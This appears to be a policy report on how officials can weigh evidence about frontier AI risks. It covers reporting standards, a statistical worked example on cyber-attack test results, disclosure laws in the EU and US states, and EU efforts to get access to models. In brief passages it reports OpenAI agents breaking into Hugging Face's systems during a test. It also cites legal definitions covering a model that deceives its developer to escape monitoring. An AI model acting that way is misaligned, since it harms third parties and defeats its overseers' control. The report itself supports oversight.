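The researchers recommend that reports include "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make a result out of date, such as further training of the model. These would be particularly easy for auditors to add, but none of the 20 reports gave any. Without them, an official reading a report months later can't tell whether its results still apply.

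### STREAM for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It focuses mainly on the test itself, whereas audit cards deal with the circumstances of a test. Its authors work at evaluation organisations, universities and research institutes, and 23 outside experts, some from governments and AI companies, commented on drafts. A reader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing.

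The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test informs, what score would count as evidence for or against it, and a sample question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques used to get the best performance from it.
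- **Model performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, forecasts for future models, the time allowed for analysis before release, and any disagreements among those interpreting the results.

Of the criteria, officials are most likely to overlook the one about what a score can show. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The testers decide in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model is dangerous. A report should therefore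 state whether its test is meant to rule out a danger or to establish one, since a test can be good for the first purpose and poor for the second.

Two of STREAM's rules are worth applying to other subjects. A developer gets credit only for information that appears in the model report itself. A developer may also withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the report.

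*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. When the test's designers later used their recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An official who read only the first result could have concluded that the new model knew no more virology than the old one.

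All three team members had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial. For most of the tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences and occasionally settled them by vote. They also invited the companies to object. They still say reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. An official working alone would probably find some criteria even harder to apply, since judging whether a report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail" requires knowing how testers normally do it.

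### Evaluation Cards

STREAM and audit cards require someone to read each report. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the EvalCards proposal mentioned earlier, presents a tool that automates part of this work. The tool is online and combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are public, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports give a different score.

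The default view, written for policy readers, shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" instead of the list of missing settings a researcher would see. The tool gives no grades, which avoids some of the problems of the AI Safety Index but leaves officials to decide how serious an omission is.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so an official can seldom check a score against a second one. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases (94 of 181).

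The tool's warning about conflicting scores uses the same 5% threshold for every test and does not account for random variation. In a test with ten attempts, one extra success changes the score by ten percentage points. The tool could therefore report a disagreement between two evaluators who had tested the same model equally well.

The tool also depends on data collected from leaderboards, existing databases and volunteers, so a setting could appear to be missing because nobody copied it from the original report. It handles benchmark scores and can't replace reading the system card, where developers describe human trials and attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour. In interviews, two policy specialists praised the tool and one said it saved a great deal of time, but Ghosh and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether readers understand it better than the original reports.

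### Assurance levels for audits

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular AI system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

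The first level, which describes the best of current practice, is the recommended starting point for all advanced AI. The second is the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out the third and fourth, because the necessary technical methods and organisations don't exist. Officials therefore have good reason to doubt any company that currently claims an audit has proved its honesty.

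The levels could also make summaries more accurate. "Independent auditors approved the model" might mean that the auditors tested it through the public interface or that they spent months reading internal records. An aide could replace the phrase with the level and one sentence on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit should state the conditions under which its findings hold and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. The obsolescence criteria in audit cards are similar.

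### A worked example with ten attempts

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. A headline writer could truthfully report that the success rate had doubled.

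Both posts do well on the AACODS checklist. The institute has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and has no model to sell, although it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. It openly states the limits of its coverage. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the institute says it can't be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. Its reporting is also balanced, since it includes the first version's failure to complete a second simulation.

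Checking the posts against STREAM reveals more gaps. STREAM covers chemistry and biology, but states that most of the standard should also apply to cybersecurity. The posts give the number of attempts and the computing budget for each. They identify the second version only as a "newer checkpoint", meaning a later saved copy of the model, and do not state which safeguards were active. They estimate that the task would take people 20 hours, but report no timed trial. A chart shows the range of progress across attempts, but neither post gives a margin of error for the success rates.

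An aide can calculate one. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed over hundreds. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval and works well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
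| Successes | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Centre of the interval | (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356 | (0.6 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.572 |
| Margin on either side | 0.248 | 0.260 |
| 95% interval | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |

Any rate between 31% and 60% fits both results, so the two versions could be equally good. The overlap does not quite settle the matter, because two intervals can overlap a little even when a direct comparison finds a significant difference. The direct comparison is like marking 20 cards with the nine successes and 11 failures, shuffling them and dealing two piles of ten. The successes would split six and three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time, well above the 5% below which researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant.

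An interval for the difference, calculated from the same Wilson limits, runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), which may be one reason the institute made only ten.

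The newer version may well be better. It also completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If the earlier version had failed all ten attempts at that simulation, chance would still produce a gap this large about 21% of the time, but two results pointing the same way are more persuasive than one. An official could ask for the institute's records of how far each attempt got, which contain more information than a count of complete successes. Equal scores call for the same caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview both succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but this does not show that they are equally capable.

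Even with only ten attempts, three successes prove that the model can complete the simulation under these conditions, whatever its exact success rate. That may be enough for a minister deciding whether to pay for better network defences.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to examine whether Anthropic had exaggerated them. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. A compilation like this saves an aide days of searching for other coverage, but it may cite the same ten attempts.

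A fair summary for the minister might read: "Government testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which suggests an improvement, but 10 attempts are too few to confirm one. Neither test shows what the model could do against a well-defended network." Unlike a headline saying that the success rate had doubled, this summary includes the small number of attempts and what the tests left out.

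### Leaving the filtering to experts

Most officials will not calculate Wilson intervals themselves, and many will rely on experts to choose and weigh the evidence for them. Gallifant and colleagues tried this approach early on with a single document, asking 12 reviewers to examine GPT-4's system card after its release. Experts do the same for the whole field in the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

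The International AI Safety Report includes unreviewed work because there would otherwise be little to report about recent models. Its 2025 edition lists the signs of a good source: an original contribution, engagement with earlier research, good-faith answers to objections, an explanation of methods and their limits, and influence among scientists. In the reference list, an asterisk marks anything published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors at for-profit AI companies.

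The asterisk is sensible and easy to use, and parliamentary libraries could copy it. It misses some conflicts of interest, since a non-profit evaluator that depends on a developer for access or payment gets no asterisk. Influence is also an awkward test for new work. A careful report by an unknown evaluator may have had no time to influence anyone, while a famous developer's system card attracts attention within hours.

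Almost a hundred experts contributed to the 2025 edition. Thirty governments, the OECD, the EU and the UN each named someone to an advisory panel, and people from companies and civil society organisations also commented on drafts. The chair and writers made the final decisions. This review was much broader than a journal's. However, the reviewers assessed the report's summary of the evidence and did not rerun the tests behind it, so they could all miss a mistake in a developer's unpublished data.

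Reviewing a report as large as the International AI Safety Report takes time. Evidence collection for the 2025 edition ended in early December 2024, and the report was published at the end of January. In between, OpenAI announced o3 results so much better than earlier models' that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about them. The team later began issuing shorter updates between editions, but the February 2026 edition came out two months before Mythos Preview and so does not cover it. Officials can rely on the report for what scientists broadly agree about a type of risk, but will need newer documents for the model currently in the news.

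### How strict the filter should be

Checklists and expert panels help officials compare documents, but they don't settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments can ask for too much evidence. They recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to postpone regulation. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related case in medicine, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

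The argument is especially strong for AI because developers control the models and most of the records. If regulators must wait for proof of harm, and companies decide who may look for it, the companies can delay regulation by doing nothing. A high standard of proof also favours risks that are easy to measure. Researchers can count wrong answers to virology questions much more easily than they can measure a gradual loss of human control over AI systems. Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first AI regulations to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their models and give outside researchers access.

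Others want strong evidence before a government restricts anything. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models in September 2024, he argued that such rules should rest on empirical evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued the same year that governments should not base restrictive policies on estimates of extinction risk that nobody can justify to the public. A mistaken rule can block useful products and burden small companies more than large ones, and a legislature may take years to repeal it.

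The cyber tests show how a rule based on too little evidence could go wrong. If a law had banned the release of any model that completed the simulation in at least half of its attempts, it would have allowed the earlier version of Mythos Preview and banned the newer one, although ten attempts can't establish that they differ. The developer could reasonably challenge such a decision in court. A more dangerous model could also have escaped the ban by luck.

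The two positions are compatible for some measures. A duty to hand over test records burdens a developer relatively little, and a government can drop it if the records prove useless, so a few worrying preprints are reasonable grounds for imposing one. A ban or a fixed pass mark needs tests that other people have repeated, with enough attempts to support the number in the law. But this compromise doesn't help with a danger that might do severe damage before there is any clear warning. Someone who takes that possibility seriously will accept more mistaken restrictions to avoid it, and a checklist can't show that they are wrong.

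A government that only collects evidence can also postpone a decision indefinitely. It can guard against this by announcing beforehand which results would lead to action, as STREAM's criterion on interpretation requires of developers. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined met that criterion. Officials could set an example by stating, before the next round of government tests, what result would make them intervene and how many attempts it would have to be based on.

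## What disclosure laws send to regulators and to the public

Officials can apply these checks only to documents they receive, and laws now determine much of what they receive. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both require developers to document how they test their most powerful models for severe risks, but the two laws differ on who may read the results. The wording of a law is good evidence of what officials are entitled to see, but it cannot show whether developers send complete documents or whether anyone at the agency reads them.

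### What the AI Office can demand

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU, to keep technical documentation up to date. According to the text quoted in *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, they have to supply it to the AI Office and national authorities only "upon request". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only one document that all providers have to publish, a summary of the content used to train the model. A member of the European Parliament can therefore learn what kinds of material went into a model, but has no right under Article 53 to see how the model did in a safety evaluation.

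Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that the Commission can also designate a model as having it. RGPD's *Article 55* says that providers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents. These duties do not require providers to publish their test results.

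If the AI Office wants to know more, it can send an information request under Article 91. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the provider has to supply, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first information requests on 29 August.

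A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also prompt an investigation by complaining to the AI Office, under Article 89(2), that the provider has broken the rules. A well-supported complaint can lead to an information request. A software company that finds a model behaving differently from its documentation could file such a complaint, although it might never see the provider's answers.

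Article 55 requires the authorities to keep what they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential under the rules in Article 78. Those rules allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Without one, UK AISI or CAISI would have to ask the developer for the same document.

Officials checking these provisions should use a current text. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, for example, reflects the Act as of 27 July 2026 and marks passages that a package of amendments changed. Copies on other websites may be older.

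### When a Model Report is due and what it contains

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to the code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they neither follow an approved code nor comply with a European standard.

Under the code as published in July 2025, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The company may redact the full report only where national security law requires it. It must keep the report up to date, generally with a new version at least every six months for its most capable models.

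The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. It also has to explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the obsolescence criteria in audit cards. For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what a score means. The company also attaches any reports by outside evaluators or explains why there are none.

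The public version of the report can be much less detailed. Signatories need to publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the test results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove commercially sensitive material. A developer could therefore meet this part of the code with a document less informative than a typical system card.

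The code requires independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A company can go without it if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it means the shortage lowers the standard of evidence the AI Office receives.

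### How much access outside evaluators get

Under the code, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to a model, but that term is vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard mentioned in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. Each level in the table includes everything in the level before it.

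| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send inputs and read outputs and the chain of reasoning; test versions without safety training or filters | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sensitive topics in the training data, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
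| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on their own data; see how likely it was to choose other words | How the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal activity | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

The deeper levels of access mainly help evaluators avoid missing a danger. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon because it lacks the knowledge, or because its safety training suppresses an answer it could give. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model has a better chance of telling which is true. More time also reduces false alarms, since evaluators can rerun a test that produced a worrying result.

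Some evaluators have not received even AL1 access. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks.

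An evaluator with deeper access could leak a model's design or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what evaluators do, but staff have to set this up and supervise it. If testing takes a long time, the developer may also keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

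The researchers matched the levels to the code by their own interpretation, based on public information about current practice. The AI Office could interpret "appropriate" differently. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues treat seeing the model's chain of reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. An official who reads that an evaluator had "grey-box access" should ask what the evaluator could see.

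### California's public report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Developers design their own safety practices, disclose them and face penalties if they mislead the public or break their own rules. The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the AI Act can cover a model that SB 53 does not.

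Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less don't have to report any safety results, only basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

Larger developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can say so and still comply. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the law, so most large developers can keep publishing the system cards they already produce.

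SB 53's deadline is its clearest improvement on voluntary disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card before the law took effect. The law counts a model as deployed when it is made available for others to use, except for those who mainly develop or evaluate it. Calling a public release "experimental" would therefore probably not excuse a similar delay now.

The required content is narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A transparency report can therefore leave out bias, privacy and the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers.

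Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They have to follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

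### What California receives in confidence

Some of the most useful evidence goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The summaries can cover internal use before a model is released and its system card is published.

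Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The table compares these duties with those in the EU.

| Law | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
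| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Confidential | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 55, through the code of practice | Model Report | AI Office | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later | Confidential, with a public summary if necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Answer to an information request | AI Office | Set in the request | Confidential | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
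| SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | By release | Public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on another agreed schedule | Confidential | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Confidential, with anonymised annual totals | $1 million per violation |

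California's penalties are small for the largest developers. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.005% of that revenue. The penalty section names only large developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case.

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They do not have to send that version to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services may have seen only the published version of a system card.

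Under SB 53, the public cannot use California's public-records law to obtain incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or reports from employees who raise concerns. The legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Legislators are more likely to see incident reports and employees' reports than summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass both kinds of report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention the summaries, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It also does not mention other states or foreign governments, so New York and the AI Office might have to ask a developer directly about an incident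 that California officials already know about.

Employees' reports can partly check the official ones. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the people most likely to know if a summary leaves something out, but an engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

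### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of how well it works. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the office to combine and anonymise the information. Only a few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

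The fullest outside assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. In their view, SB 53 responds to a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence for later decisions. Casper and his co-authors wanted the first AI regulations to do the same.

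Singer and colleagues say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and verify companies' claims, and needs to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. These questions concern how to run the system, not whether companies' confidential summaries are accurate, which only someone with access to the summaries could determine.

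The team had unusual expertise and some obvious interests. One member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 California report that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Another author has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved. Even so, readers should not treat the report as the judgment of people with no stake in the approach.

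A case from July 2026 shows why people worry about incident reporting. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition may therefore not cover an attack on another company in which nobody is hurt. Governor Newsom responded in September by asking for recommendations to extend it to such cases (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

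Newsom also asked for ways for independent bodies to verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. SB 53 does not require such verification, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals had included third-party audits.

California published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, and the announcement is a political document that contrasts California with the Trump administration. But Newsom had also signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813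 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, groups these laws with California's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

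New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A faster report will usually contain less, because the company may not yet know what went wrong, but it gives officials a chance to act while the problem continues.

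Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. For officials elsewhere, this may become the most valuable of the state laws, since an auditor can compare a company's published claims with its internal records. Its value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and how much of their findings the public can read. An annual audit will also miss any model that a company releases and replaces between audits.

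### Evaluation duties that US agencies already have

No federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and federal testing of advanced models depends on voluntary agreements. But Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that existing law gives the US government the authority and the duty to keep evaluating the AI it uses. They cite the Government Performance and Results Act, under which agencies measure their results, and the Evidence Act, under which agencies plan evaluations. Procurement law adds ways to check what a contractor delivers.

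Instructions from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, apply similar ideas to AI. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test a system in realistic conditions before deployment, write an assessment of its expected benefits and risks, have someone independent within the agency review that assessment, and keep monitoring the system. Agencies must also ensure their contracts let them test what they buy.

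That last duty matters because a vendor can forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought a licence for an AI product whose terms prohibited any "test or review". The school negotiated the restriction's removal at the last minute. A federal agency in the same position could have cited its own rules.

The argument is persuasive for AI that agencies buy and use, such as a program that helps decide who receives benefits, but much weaker for the risks that SB 53 covers. An agency can test whether a chatbot gives its staff accurate answers, but a contract for office software doesn't normally entitle it to the developer's internal tests on biological weapons. Some of the rules are also easy to change. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, although it kept much of the testing that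 went with them.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty achieves little without independent evaluators and money to pay them. Legislators who want evidence on a model the government already uses may not need a new law, because they can ask the agency for its test results and impact assessment. These may tell them more about the agency's use of the model than the developer's system card does.

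### Fuller reports or wider scrutiny

The laws in Europe and California assume that companies will tell a regulator things they would not tell the public. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain why this might be so and propose a system based on it. Disclosure can put developers' trade secrets and reputation at risk and expose them to lawsuits, and they may worry that competitors will stay silent. A duty to disclose test results could also discourage a company from testing thoroughly.

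One proposal would give different readers different information. Only governments would learn how a company trains its models and where it plans to use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, only the government would learn where a company's data centres are, but other developers and independent experts would also be told when a model had discovered a new software vulnerability. Developers that shared no information would not receive any from other developers.

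Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information is hard to separate from commercial secrets. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard that other developers could use and a commercial secret. They also suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, and punishing false reports. SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk but offers no such protection.

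The general public would not receive disclosures under this proposal. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of the other authors were employed there, so it is unsurprising that the proposal takes companies' concerns seriously. But it would give independent experts more information than either the AI Act or SB 53 guarantees them. Gillian Hadfield, another of its authors, later advised California on its November 2026 recommendations.

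The proposal also demands a lot of the governments that receive reports, which need to keep secrets, understand the technical content, have the power and resources to act on it, and be impartial. SB 53 addresses secrecy by limiting who may read the summaries of risks from internal use. It does much less to ensure that the Office of Emergency Services has people who can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one.

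The claim that confidentiality produces fuller reports is plausible, but it is inferred from companies' incentives rather than from a comparison of reports. Researchers could test it by comparing a company's Model Report with its public system card for the same model, but few people outside the company and the AI Office can currently read both.

Keeping a report secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes that the intended reader might miss. Reed and colleagues could spot OpenAI's misleading virology score for o3 because the report was public. If OpenAI had sent the score only to a regulator, the error might have gone unnoticed unless someone at the agency knew the test well.

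Confidentiality also makes it harder for governments to learn from one another. A developer could describe the same incident differently to regulators in California, New York and the European Union, and perhaps no official would see all three versions. A small country with no testing institute and no reporting law would have only the public summary.

Regulators can reduce these drawbacks without publishing anything dangerous. They could ask an outside evaluator to read the full report and state publicly whether the summary is fair, as METR has offered to do for redactions in a developer's safety document. They could also agree to keep one another's information confidential and compare the reports they receive. The AI Office could publish how many Model Reports arrived late, how many lacked an outside evaluation and how often it had to ask for more. None of these figures would reveal a trade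 secret, and officials in other countries could use them to judge how far to trust a summary they cannot check.

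## Case report: the European Commission and frontier model evidence in 2026

Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for advanced models during the first seven months of 2026, although developers had been required to follow them since 2025. During those months, the Commission relied on what companies published or chose to share.

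Most of the public evidence about the Commission's dealings with developers comes from statements by its officials, who had an interest in showing that the law worked, and from journalists quoting unnamed sources.

### Access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it to only about 40 organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only one of these organisations outside the United States. Commission officials could read what Anthropic and UK AISI had published about the model, but they could not repeat any of the tests or run new ones on software that European hospitals and power companies use.

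The narrow release may also have meant that Anthropic did not have to give the AI Office a Model Report, because that duty begins only when a model goes on the EU market.

By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. When a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had turned down a request or the Commission had only hoped for an offer.

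OpenAI approached the Commission and offered it access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had not decided who would use it, but Regnier mentioned the AI Office, the department for digital policy and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, which relays reporting by CNBC, says the EU gained access that month. This was useful, but the company had chosen which model to offer and when.

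Anthropic told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, and CNBC's sources said the Trump administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. The delay is therefore poor evidence of how willing Anthropic was to let European officials test its model.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over what kind of access ENISA would get and how much. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, but later eased the restrictions.

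On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later model in the series, and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

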